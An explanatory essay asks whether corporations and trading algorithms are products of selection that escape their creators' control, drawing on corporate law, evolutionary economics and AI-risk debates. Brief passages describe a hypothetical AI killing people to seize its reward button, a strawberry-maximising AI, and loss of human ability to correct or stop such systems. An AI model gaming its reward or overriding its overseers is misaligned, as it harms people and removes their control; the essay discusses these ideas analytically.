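# Companies and Trading Algorithms as Products of Selection: Have They Escaped Human Control?

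## What is being compared, and why

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as one person, able to own property, make contracts, sue and outlive its members. A trading algorithm is a program that decides when, where and at what price to buy or sell, without a person approving each order. Both come up regularly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because a company or a market can do harm that nobody in it decided to cause.

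In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes that technology improves human life, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a parent buys one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. If the cheapest way to make the batteries poisons a river, and rivals will undercut any firm that pays for a cleaner method, the company may poison the river even though none of these people wants it to.

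Programs can produce the same effect with fewer people involved. Alexander also mentions two bidding programs that together pushed the price of a book on fly genetics past $20 million. Programs can cause such a spiral by following their owners' simple instructions exactly. If one seller's program always sets its price 1 per cent below its rival's, and the rival's program always sets its price 25 per cent above the first's, the price rises by almost 24 per cent each round, and a $100 book passes $20 million in the fifty-eighth round.

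### The corporation

*Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists five features that business corporations share across legal systems: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management by a board, and ownership by investors.

Legal personality is the strangest of these, and an English case of 1897 shows how far it goes. Aron Salomon had made boots in the East End of London for over thirty years when he turned his business into a company. The law required seven members, so six relatives took one share each and Salomon kept control. The company bought the business from him for more than £39,000, an optimistic price, and paid £10,000 of it in debentures, which are loans secured on a company's property. Then trade slumped, workers went on strike, and the company failed with debts it could not pay. As Farrar (1998) recounts in *Frankenstein Incorporated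 or Fools’ Parliament?*, two courts ruled against Salomon, and the first held that he must cover the creditors' losses himself. The House of Lords overturned both rulings because it considered the company "a different person altogether" from the people who had formed it, even though one man ran it and took the profits. Salomon was therefore not liable for its debts.

Limited liability similarly separates investors from the company's liabilities. Someone who pays £100 for shares in a company that later causes £1 billion of damage can lose only the £100. *The Corporate Monster Metaphor* (Crofts, 2022) concludes that the law does not require investors to care what harm a company does in pursuit of profit. Transferable shares separate investors from the company further, since a shareholder who dislikes what it is doing can sell to a stranger, and the company carries on.

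Shareholders do not run the business either. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which governs many of the largest American companies, a board manages the company's affairs or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the board and must consent to some major transactions, but the directors make the ordinary business decisions. Scholars even disagree about whether shareholders own the company. Some hold that they own only their shares, because no one can own a legal person. Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, argues that they do own it, because they hold the right to make decisions that no contract settles and a claim on the income left after the company has paid everyone else.

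The state can also claim to be a creator of companies. For centuries, states created corporations by charter, a legal act that also set the corporation's powers. The Muscovy Company and the East India Company were chartered for purposes that were partly public and partly private. In 1844, Britain introduced a simpler method by letting founders form a company by registering it.

### The trading algorithm and the order book

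Stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of how many shares people are offering to buy or sell at each price. Here is one for an imaginary share.

| Order | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.04 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 100 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.95 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.80 | 300 |

Suppose one firm placed both the order to buy 400 shares at $9.99 and the order to sell 300 at $10.02. That firm is a market maker. It offers both to buy and to sell, and hopes to earn the difference between its two prices, here 3 cents a share. It risks a loss if the price falls while it holds the shares. Many market makers today are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. These programs can withdraw an order about as fast as they can place one.

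Now someone sells 800 shares at once, at the best prices in the order book. The sale uses up the 100 at $10.00, the 400 at $9.99 and 300 of those at $9.95, for an average of just under $9.98. If the market maker's program had cancelled its buy order a moment earlier, the last 200 shares would have sold for only $9.80, and the price would have dropped 2 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent.

Cancelling the order removed liquidity, the ease with which something can be traded in large amounts without moving its price much. A firm that cancels is sensibly protecting itself, but when many firms do so within the same few seconds, prices can collapse, as American share prices did for some minutes in May 2010.

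### Selection, design and learning

Selection is the change in a population that occurs when some variants survive or grow more than others and pass on their traits. It can act on things that are not alive, such as trading rules. Suppose two rules start with equal sums of money. Rule A earns 10 per cent a year and reinvests it, while rule B breaks even. Rule A controls 72 per cent of the money after ten years and 87 per cent after twenty. Trading in this market now largely follows rule A, although nobody rewrote a program and perhaps nobody knows why rule A is profitable.

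Under selection, the mix of rules can change while each rule stays fixed. This differs from design, in which a designer foresees an effect and picks the part that will produce it, and from learning, in which a single person or program changes its own behaviour in response to results.

Planning, learning and selection all shape real companies at once. A chain of shops may put sweets by the till because a manager planned it, because staff noticed what sold, or because the chains that put them elsewhere closed down. A selected entity is one whose traits are explained by what survived or grew rather than by what anyone decided, so the chain is a selected entity in this respect only in the last case. A visitor to the shop cannot tell which of the three explanations is correct.

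Langlois applies the word "evolved" to the corporation as a legal form, which developed gradually from medieval church bodies through chartered trading companies to today's public company. A legal form can spread because legislators copy it, without any firm failing. The comparison with AI depends instead on whether competition shapes how particular firms behave.

### From Frankenstein to slow AI

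Unease about companies as artificial creatures is much older than computers. Crofts traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 likened corporations to worms in the entrails of the state. Lamoreaux and Novak quote US Chief Justice John Marshall, who in 1819 called the corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible".

The lasting image, of the corporation as Frankenstein's monster, came from Maurice Wormser, a law professor at Fordham University. In *Frankenstein, Incorporated*, written during the Depression, Wormser (1931) argued that a legal form originally meant to serve the public good had become a cloak for dishonest business. Wormser reasoned that corporations owed the state a deep duty because the state had created them. Justice Louis Brandeis used the image in a dissent two years later, and it has been common ever since. Crofts points out that it fits badly in one respect, because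 the monster has a single brain, while in a large company it can be very hard to find the mind that intended anything.

Wormser's monster had a maker but no competitors, whereas later writers who compared companies to AI added market pressure. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 blog post, begins with a thought experiment in which people reward an AI by pressing a button, until the AI works out that it can get more presses by killing them and automating the button. The post argues that a market of profit-seeking firms is already something like this AI. The pursuit of profit tracked human welfare closely for a long time, though the two were never the same, and perhaps it no longer does so.

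In December 2017, two science fiction writers brought the idea to a much larger audience. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang was puzzled that such a machine could outthink everyone yet never ask whether what it was doing was good, until he realised that companies already behave this way. He grants that the people who run companies are capable of such reflection, but argues that capitalism does not reward them for it. In his view, the technologists who fear AI have imagined a threat that resembles themselves.

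Charles Stross gave a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig the same month. The published text, *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and comes closer than Chiang to an account of selection. Companies make all sorts of things, but they all have to bring in money, because any that doesn't will go bust or be taken over by a larger company. Writers on AI call this pattern, in which agents with quite different final aims pursue the same means, instrumental convergence. Stross adds that the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had shrunk from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20.

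He does not think people are helpless, since regulators gave drivers seat belts and crumple zones. But he thinks regulators fail when people from the industry end up staffing them, or when a rule comes too late to matter. The European notice about website cookies, for example, came in 2011, after other ways of tracking people had spread.

People who worry about AI had mixed reactions to the comparison. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander accepted the likeness but objected to the conclusion Chiang drew from it. He argued that evolution pushes steadily towards reproduction, capitalism towards money and politics towards winning elections, so it is no surprise that a future AI with a fixed goal would resemble a company. A fusion power plant likewise resembles a star, yet nobody concludes that fusion plants are impossible. AISafety.info, an introductory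 site on AI risk, describes companies as superintelligent only in a limited sense. They can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could, but they cannot play good chess at one second a move, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have found general relativity.

Trading programs have had a smaller part in this history. They matter most in Alexander's 2016 essay, which imagines the battery company replacing its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots, its chief executive with software and its shareholders with an automated investment fund. Each replacement raises profit. By the end, the company has no people left who want things for themselves, and it sells batteries to other companies like it. Alexander offered the scenario as a way to see how far human wishes still constrain the economy, and did not expect it to come true.

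### Four premises and two conclusions

Few of these writers set out their reasoning in steps. In its full form the comparison needs four premises.

1. Companies and trading algorithms are products of selection for profit.
2. They behave as if they had aims.
3. What they do departs from what their creators intended.
4. Their creators cannot correct or stop them.

The second premise uses "as if" in the sense that a thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees. Nobody has to believe that it wants anything. "Creators" means those who bring an entity into being and are meant to direct it: founders, shareholders, chartering states, or a program's owners. They may well disagree about what they intended. The fourth premise claims disempowerment, meaning a lasting loss of the ability to change or end an entity, shown when people try to do so and fail. Creators who are merely unhappy with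 the results, or who have never tried to intervene, do not meet that description. The fly-genetics sellers show the difference between the last two premises. Neither seller intended the absurd price, but either could have typed in a new one.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the similarity between companies and AI. One is that advanced AI poses the same danger on a larger scale. Companies already pursue money past the point where it does anyone much good, but they do so slowly, through human employees who can object, resign or call the police. An AI system might work far faster and need no employees.

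The other conclusion is that people already live safely with such things. Companies outperform any individual at many tasks and have aims that are not humanity's, yet people grew much richer over the centuries in which companies spread. Law and competition have limited the damage, so another powerful entity with its own aims need not be a catastrophe. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has defended a similar argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, denies that companies are enough like a superintelligence to be evidence about one.

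Both sides can accept the first three premises, but they disagree about the fourth. People who sound the alarm also disagree about it among themselves. Stross comes close to asserting it, since he thinks that companies have already captured democratic institutions. Others think that people do control companies, but only because companies are slow and consist of people, so they would lose control of anything faster. The reassuring conclusion requires that the fourth premise be false of companies, and that whatever makes it false of them also work on AI.

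## Are firms selected? Conditions, equations and evidence

Selection has a fairly exact meaning in biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection: its members must differ from one another, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most often cited summary. Lewontin was writing about living things, but the conditions do not mention genes, so a population of firms could in principle meet them.

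Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues note in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (2010) that firms differ in size, efficiency and inventiveness no matter how narrowly industries are defined, and that these differences last for years.

Inheritance is harder to find, because most firms do not descend from other firms. The usual answer, which the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), is that routines play the part of genes. A routine is a way of doing something that a firm repeats without deciding afresh each time, such as how it sets prices, whom it hires or when it reorders stock. New staff learn routines from existing staff, so a routine can outlast everyone who was present when it began. The analogy is loose in one respect. A firm with poor results may search for better routines and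 keep what it finds, as if a giraffe could stretch its neck and have long-necked calves. Nelson and Winter accepted this and called their theory Lamarckian, after the biologist who believed that animals could pass on traits acquired during their lives.

A firm succeeds by growing and fails by shrinking or closing. It reproduces, in a sense, when it opens a branch that works like the others, or when a manager leaves to found a rival and brings along the old employer's habits (a spin-off). Routines also spread by imitation, which can happen without any firm growing, shrinking or closing. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, distinguish subset selection, in which some members of a population drop out and the rest stay as they were, from generative selection, in which successful members also give rise to new copies with variations. Bankruptcies on their own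 produce only subset selection, which cannot add anything new to the population.

### Do the survivors maximise profit?

Economists became interested in selection because critics objected to their assumption that firms maximise profit, arguing that no manager knows enough to do that. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, agreed with the critics but argued that economists could still make predictions. Suppose thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving will be on that road. Someone who knows where the petrol is can predict this without assuming that any driver planned the route. If the petrol moves to another road, the traffic will move too, even though no driver has changed course.

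Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. If wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour gain a cost advantage, so more of them survive and the average firm ends up using less labour. This happens even if every employer truthfully tells a researcher that they have no intention of adjusting their workforce.

Alchian insisted that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, which means being better than its actual competitors. Someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Many readers have taken him to show more than this. Econlib, an online economics library, summarises his argument as saying that surviving firms came close to maximising profits "by luck or by design". Alchian also warned against treating a firm's long life as proof of skill. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins, at one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped as soon as its players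 were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A hundred-year-old business may owe its age to the same kind of luck. Alchian also doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best possible policy. He compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound.

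Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that, whether businesses act from habit, by chance or for some other reason, those whose behaviour happens to match that of a well-informed profit maximiser will prosper and expand, while the others will lose resources. He concluded that economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised profit. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the origins and evolution of Alchian's paper, evolutionary economists praise the paper for reviving their tradition, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation.

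Winter began criticizing Friedman's argument in 1964 and later continued with Nelson. Selection requires behaviour that persists, which led Winter to focus on routines. A firm that decides by tossing a coin may do well and grow this year, but it will toss the coin again next year, so it has no tendency to repeat the decisions that made it grow. Profitable firms must also expand. A successful trading strategy does so almost automatically if its owner reinvests the gains, but the owners of a firm may spend the profits or prefer to stay small. Selection cannot spread a policy that no firm has tried, or one that would do best in normal times if every firm that followed it failed in the last slump. Finally, a large firm with mediocre managers may have such low costs that it drives a small one with excellent managers out of business.

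Selection may still act on firms, but its strength depends mainly on how long the differences between them last and how closely their growth follows profit. Economists have since measured both.

### Separating selection from decisions

The chain of shops in the previous section might have sweets by its tills because of planning, learning or selection, and a visitor could not tell which. Someone with several years of records for every chain could learn more by using an equation from evolutionary theory that George Price published in 1970. The equation splits the change in a population's average into a part due to some members growing more than others and a part due to the members themselves changing.

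Suppose two chains have 1,000 tills each, with sweets at 20 per cent of chain A's tills and 60 per cent of chain B's, so that 40 per cent of all tills have sweets. Over the next year, A stays the same size while B grows by 10 per cent and equips its new shops like its old ones. Now 860 of the 2,100 tills have sweets, or about 41 per cent. This rise is due to selection, because neither chain changed its policy. If both chains had also decided to put sweets at another 5 per cent of their tills, that decision would have added 5 percentage points, just over five times as much as selection did.

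Price's equation gives the same result in a form that works for any number of firms:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w Δz) / W

z is a firm's trait, Z is the average of the trait across firms, weighted by size, and Δ means "change in". A firm's growth factor is w (1.00 for chain A and 1.10 for chain B), and W is the population's growth factor, here 1.05. The term with Cov, the covariance, is the selection effect. It is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster. Chain A is 0.05 below the average growth factor and 0.2 below the average trait, while B is above both averages by the same amounts. The product of the two gaps is 0.01 for each chain, so the covariance is 0.01, and dividing by 1.05 gives 0.0095. The term with E, a size-weighted average, is the change within firms. It is zero if neither chain changes its policy and 0.050 if both managers make their decision.

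Selection could eventually raise the average as much as the managers did. If B kept growing by 10 per cent a year and A stayed the same size, the average would reach 0.450 in the sixth year. But selection could never raise it above 0.600, the higher of the two chains' starting values.

The equation only describes what happened, not why. B may have grown because it had better sites, not because it sold sweets. The within-firm term also covers more than managers' decisions. It includes changes that occur because A's managers copy B or its staff discover that sweets sell. It also includes the effect of A closing its least profitable shops, even though this amounts to selection among A's branches. *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* (Holm, 2014) shows that researchers can apply the equation within itself, first to industries and then to the firms in each industry.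 They could apply it to each firm's branches in the same way.

### What happens to productivity

Economists have mostly applied this kind of accounting to productivity, which is how much a firm or factory produces from its inputs. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) used the US census of manufactures to follow individual plants from 1977 to 1987. In that time, plants that opened or expanded created jobs equal to about 39 per cent of manufacturing employment, and plants that closed or shrank destroyed jobs equal to about 46 per cent. Most of this churn was within narrowly defined industries, so there was ample opportunity for selection among similar plants.

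The table divides productivity growth into its sources. For the United States, it combines two terms that Foster and colleagues report separately, because Holm shows that together they equal Price's within-firm term.

| Data | Change within survivors | Shift between survivors | Entry and exit | Shift between industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues: US plants, 1977–87 | 63% | 8% | 29% | left out |
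| Holm: Danish firms, 1992–99 | −6% | 64% | 65% | −22% |
| Holm: Danish firms, 2000–10 | 30% | 22% | 33% | 15% |
| Holm: Danish firms, 2000–08, in one step | 29% | 28% | 36% | 6% |
| Holm: Danish firms, 2000–08, year by year | −22% | 102% | 19% | 1% |

In the American data, most of the improvement in productivity took place inside plants that stayed open. The shift of work towards plants that were already productive contributed between −13 and 10 per cent of the improvement, depending on the method, while entry and exit contributed 25 to 31 per cent. Entry and exit raised productivity because new plants were more productive than the ones that had closed.

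Growth can be a very poor measure of success, as the steel industry shows. In 1980 the average American steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 workers, and by 1985 at one with 4,000. Many of the surviving mills had become much more productive while cutting their workforces. If fitness were measured by size, these mills would count as less fit even though they had improved.

The American figures also cover plants rather than firms, so when a company moves production from its worst factory to its best one, this adds to the "shift between survivors", although a manager decided it. Holm avoids this problem by using firms, and measures productivity as value added per full-time worker. In the Danish data for the 1990s, selection looks much stronger. Firm selection, the shift towards productive firms, accounted for 64 per cent of productivity growth, and the exit of unproductive firms for another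 30 per cent. But productivity grew by only 3.4 per cent in those seven years, so firm selection added about 0.3 per cent a year. At the same time, labour was moving into less productive industries such as retail, which is why the last column is negative.

The two rows for 2000 to 2008 cover the same firms in the same years and differ only in how Holm made the comparison. Comparing 2000 directly with 2008 gives a selection effect of 28 per cent, while comparing each year with the next and adding up the results gives 102 per cent. The selection term relates a firm's growth to its productivity at the start of the period, and productivity in 2000 predicts growth in 2007 less well than productivity in 2006 does.

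Errors in the data probably also exaggerate the yearly figure. If a firm reports too few staff one year, it looks more productive than it is, and when it corrects the number the next year, it seems to have grown and become less productive. This adds to measured selection and subtracts from measured change within firms, although the firm itself hasn't changed. The longer comparison seems the better guide to lasting changes in what firms are like.

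Selection also depends on the state of the economy. Between 2000 and 2003, when Danish output stagnated, the yearly shifts towards more productive firms added 11.6 per cent to productivity, compared with 4.5 per cent during the four-year expansion that followed. Foster and colleagues likewise found that the movement of work between plants contributed more in downturns. Firms can keep idle machinery and odd policies while demand is strong, but this becomes harder when orders fall sharply.

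### Growth, profit and survival

These decompositions add up the results of selection without showing how closely any one firm's growth depends on its performance. Bottazzi and colleagues tested this directly on French and Italian manufacturers with at least 20 employees from around 1990 to 2004. More productive firms were persistently more profitable, as most theories predict, but neither productivity nor profitability predicted sales growth well. The pattern held across industries and in both countries, and they attribute it to "large degrees of behavioural freedom". This supports Winter's doubt that profitable firms would expand. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2013) reports a similarly weak link in the United States and several European countries, although selection had more effect on small and medium-sized firms.

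Firms' growth hardly follows their productivity, yet selection explains a fair share of productivity growth in Denmark. This is partly because studies that measure a firm's size by its sales nearly always find weaker selection than those that count its workers. The rest of the explanation comes from the Price equation, where the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope that relates growth to the trait. Selection can therefore move the average a long way if firms differ enough, even when most of their growth has other causes. From 2007 to 2010, the correlation between a Danish firm's productivity and its later growth was only 0.03, yet shifts of labour between firms, including between industries, accounted for 83 per cent of productivity growth.

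Productivity may also be the wrong trait to measure, since a firm needs profit to survive. Suppose one plant makes 100 tonnes of goods per worker and sells them at $10 a tonne, while another makes 90 tonnes per worker and gets $12 a tonne because it has no rivals nearby. Statistics based on sales would show the second plant as 8 per cent more productive, although it makes 10 per cent less per worker. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), studied industries with separate data on prices and quantities. They found that efficient plants tended to charge less, and that efficiency and strong demand each helped a plant to survive. Earlier studies had mixed the two and so underestimated the effect of both. Selection is therefore stronger than the older figures suggest, but it favours profitable plants, and a plant can be profitable because it is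 efficient or because it has no local competitors.

### How long companies last

If companies died young and nearly always from commercial failure, selection would act strongly on them regardless of the growth figures. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues examined more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Most of their estimates of the half-life, the time in which half of a group of companies disappears, were 10 to 12 years.

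Few of these deaths were failures in the ordinary sense. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for 8 per cent. Much of the rest was classed as "other" or as companies that left the stock market. When a rival buys a company because it is doing well, the company counts as dead, even though its routines may spread through the buyer's whole business. This differs from biology, where being eaten rarely helps an organism leave more descendants.

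More surprisingly, a company's risk of dying hardly depended on its age. If companies had fixed traits and the market steadily removed the bad ones, older companies should be safer, because the weak ones of their generation would already be gone. Perhaps companies lose their advantages, or the market changes around them. The harshest selection may also take place before a company reaches the stock market. Bottazzi and colleagues report that around half of new firms die within five years in every country for which there is evidence.

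British companies show much the same pattern. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* describes a study in which only 19 of 1,513 listed companies survived from 1948 to 2018. About half of the companies lasted ten years in almost any part of the period, which is enough to explain the small number of survivors, since halving 1,513 seven times leaves 12. This steady rate does not fit well with Stross's picture of corporate lives getting much shorter, but his figures were for time spent in the S&P 500, and a company can drop out of an index and stay in business.

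### How much is selected and how much is chosen

A reasonable estimate is that selection accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of the change in productivity over about a decade. In Denmark from 2000 to 2010, the shift towards productive firms and the exit of unproductive ones accounted for 27 per cent. In the American data, shifts between surviving plants, together with all entry and exit, accounted for 37 per cent. That figure is generous, because it counts every new plant as selection even though someone decided to build it. The Danish figure for the 1990s is far higher, at 94 per cent, but productivity grew little in that decade. The first premise, that companies are products of selection for profit, is therefore too strong. Selection shapes firms, especially small ones and especially in slumps, but the people inside them are usually responsible for more of the change.

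These studies did not measure the traits that worry people who compare companies with AI, such as a willingness to pollute or to mislead customers. Andersen and Holm point out that a population of firms ultimately evolves in its underlying characteristics, which need not move steadily in one direction as productivity tends to. To find out whether selection makes companies pollute more, someone would have to record how each firm in an industry treats its waste over many years and apply Price's equation to that trait.

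A defender of the premise could fairly object that the equation understates what competition does, because managers make their choices under the threat of selection. In Alexander's story, the battery company's managers may start poisoning the river because they expect cheaper rivals to ruin them, long before any clean company has gone bankrupt. The equation would record this as a change within firms. But such a company is not a selected entity in the sense used here, because its behaviour follows from someone's forecast. The same managers could switch back within months if a fine made the dirty method more expensive. If the dirty firms had instead outgrown the clean ones without ever changing their routines, the fine would work only as fast as the dirty firms lost market share.

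How much choice managers have depends on their profit margins. Suppose the clean method costs 5 per cent of sales. A company that would otherwise earn 12 per cent can adopt it and still earn 7 per cent. A rival using the dirty method will earn more, but the French and Italian evidence suggests it won't necessarily grow faster. A company that would otherwise earn 2 per cent will lose money if it uses the clean method, and it will close unless its owners keep covering the losses.

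## How profit selects among trading strategies

Trading programs fit Lewontin's conditions better than firms do. A copy of a program behaves exactly like the original, whereas a firm's routines drift as its staff change. Growth also follows profit more closely, as long as owners reinvest their gains. But returns depend heavily on luck, so selection may take a very long time to favour the better of two strategies.

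### Investors, managers and back-tests

Selection can act on strategies at three levels. The most visible is the movement of money between funds. If a pension scheme moves $50 million from a fund that did badly to one that did well, less money follows the first fund's strategy and more follows the second's, though neither strategy has changed. People designed both strategies, and the scheme's trustees chose how to judge them, perhaps by last year's return or by a five-year record. But nobody chose how much of the market's money would follow each strategy.

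Managers do something similar inside a fund when they cut losing teams or programs. A firm with forty programs might switch off any that loses more than $2 million. Its managers set that limit, divide up the money and hire the people who write new programs. After a few years, most surviving programs may buy after prices fall sharply, even if the firm never planned to specialise in this.

Selection can also happen before a program trades. A researcher might generate 10,000 versions of a rule, back-test each one by applying it to past prices, and keep the twenty that would have earned the most. Training a single neural network is learning in the sense used earlier, because one program changes in response to its results, but a firm that trains 500 networks and keeps the best five is selecting. The researcher chooses the candidates, the data and the score, but nobody chooses the winning rule,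 and the researcher may not know why it did well. A program found this way is a selected entity, whereas one that someone wrote by hand is not, even if investors later give it more money. The market's mix of strategies may still be a selected entity in that case.

### Strategies as species

In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, Doyne Farmer, a physicist who had worked in trading, treats a strategy as a species and the money invested in it as the size of its population. He accepts that people decide where the money goes, but argues that they like profit and trust what has worked before, which makes the overall result fairly regular. In his simplest model, a strategy's capital grows by a share of its latest profit, plus any money added for other reasons, such as when a company wants to reduce a risk. This leads to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey.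 Two strategies may compete, one may live off the other, or each may benefit from the other's presence.

Traders who use the same strategy always compete for the same profit. Suppose a share reliably rises by 1 per cent every Friday. A trader who buys on Thursday pushes up Thursday's price, which leaves less of a rise for Friday. If each $1 million of buying removes 0.1 percentage points of the rise, a trader who invests $5 million reduces it to 0.5 per cent and earns $25,000. One who invests $10 million removes the whole rise and earns nothing.

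A trader who understands this will stop at $5 million, leaving half the pattern, while one who reinvests every gain will keep growing until the pattern disappears. If nine traders each try to maximise their own profit, a tenth of the original rise will remain, according to Farmer's formula for how much they invest. Strategies therefore tend to weaken the patterns they profit from as they grow, and how much depends partly on whether their owners limit what they invest. Farmer adds from experience that even the best traders find the right size hard to estimate and can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

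Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market with one share, one bond and three strategies. Value investors estimate the share's worth from its dividends and buy when it looks cheap. Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Noise traders act mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying when the share is cheap. Each strategy's wealth, W, changes from one day to the next according to its return:

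W(t+1) = (1 + f × return) × W(t)

The number f measures how strongly the money in a strategy responds to its returns. If f is 1, a strategy that returns 25 per cent grows by 25 per cent. If f is 3, it grows by 75 per cent, because outside investors add another 50 per cent. This is roughly the strongest response that Chevalier and Ellison found among established mutual funds. Losses shrink a strategy by the same multiple.

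The returns depended on how much money each strategy held. Value investors and trend followers earned less as their own strategy grew, while value investors earned more when noise traders had more money to lose. With about 43 per cent of the wealth in noise trading, 34 per cent in value investing and 23 per cent in trend following, all three earned about 2 per cent a year. This is the model's efficient point, where no strategy has an advantage that would draw in more money.

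On average, wealth moved towards this point from most starting positions, but single runs of the simulation varied widely. After 200 simulated years, wealth was often still more than 20 per cent away from it. The main obstacle was luck in the returns rather than slow-moving money. Making money chase returns harder did little to help, since values of f between 0.1 and 3 gave much the same speed. With f at 5, a fund nearly always went bankrupt, because a price move of 20 per cent in one day could wipe out any fund on the wrong side of it. More erratic noise traders slowed the approach noticeably.

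People designed all three strategies in this model, and selection only changed their shares of the wealth. Real traders invent new strategies all the time, and Scholl and colleagues leave open whether this would make markets more or less stable. A real market would also change beyond recognition in far less than 200 years.

### How long selection takes

A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above a safe return, divided by the variability of its returns, usually their standard deviation over a year. If a strategy beats safe bonds by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5. Scholl and colleagues give about the same figure for holding the shares in the S&P 500.

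Over t years, the average gain adds up to t times the yearly gain. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of t. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S will therefore be ahead of the safe return by about S × √t standard deviations. If its ratio is better than a benchmark's by ΔS, its lead over the benchmark is about ΔS × √t. Someone who wants a lead of s standard deviations before trusting it must wait until ΔS × √t equals s, which gives

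time in years ≈ (s/ΔS)²

| Advantage in Sharpe ratio (ΔS) | Time for a lead of 2 standard deviations | Time for a lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 years | 1,600 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 64 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 16 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 2 weeks | 2 months |

A worthless strategy will gain a lead of two standard deviations by luck alone about once in 44 tries. The formula assumes a constant market and returns that follow a bell curve. Real markets change and real returns include more extreme values, so the true times are longer.

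Gains start to compound at once, and investors often act on a single good year, before there is statistical proof that a strategy is better. But with an advantage of 0.1, luck will typically have more influence than merit on which strategy is ahead during the first hundred years. Growth also takes time. Farmer calculates that a fund earning 25 per cent a year needs roughly thirty years to turn $1 million into $1 billion by reinvesting its profits, or ten years if outside money helps it double every year.

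### Where selection is fast

High-frequency traders can have far larger advantages. In *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, using an American regulator's records, which identified every trader. Between August 2010 and August 2012, the median high-frequency firm had a Sharpe ratio of 4.3, compared with a long-run figure of 0.31 for the S&P 500. A quarter of the firms had ratios above 9.10, and a tenth had ratios above 12.68.

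An advantage of 4 in the Sharpe ratio becomes clear in three months. A firm with a ratio of 9.10 will pull two standard deviations ahead of the median firm in about nine weeks. The ratios are this high because the firms make many small trades each day and hold little overnight, so that much of the luck cancels out within the day. Virtu, a high-frequency firm, told prospective shareholders that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days.

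The figures for the E-mini leave out most costs, including computers and staff, so the firms' true Sharpe ratios were lower. Ratios were also lower in Sweden, where *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 firms trading 25 large companies' shares from 2010 to 2014. A tenth of the firms had ratios above 11.14, but the median was only 1.61. It would take a year and a half to distinguish the median firm from one that breaks even. So selection is very fast among some high-frequency firms, but not all.

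The Swedish firms' results were probably not just luck, because they persisted. The month-to-month persistence of their Sharpe ratios was 0.763, on a scale where 0 means that one month's ratio doesn't help predict the next month's and 1 means that the firms keep exactly the same relative positions. By contrast, past performance is generally little help in predicting which mutual funds will do well.

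In Sweden, trading firms earned more by being faster than their rivals. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from around 62 microseconds in 2010 to around 10 in 2014, but the increase in speed did not raise the typical firm's revenue, since its rivals had become faster too. Firms new to a share were slower and earned less. During their first month, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely than established firms to stop trading that share on any given day. Stopping trading in one share is more like switching off a program than going out of business, so this is some evidence of selection inside firms.

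However, people deliberately produced much of the speed. The Stockholm exchange introduced faster paid connections in 2011 and 2012, and firms that moved up the speed ranking as a result earned more. Competition determined how much this speed was worth, but engineers and managers decided to buy it. Measuring how much of the industry's gain in speed was due to selection would require applying Price's equation to the firms' reaction times.

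### Selecting the lucky

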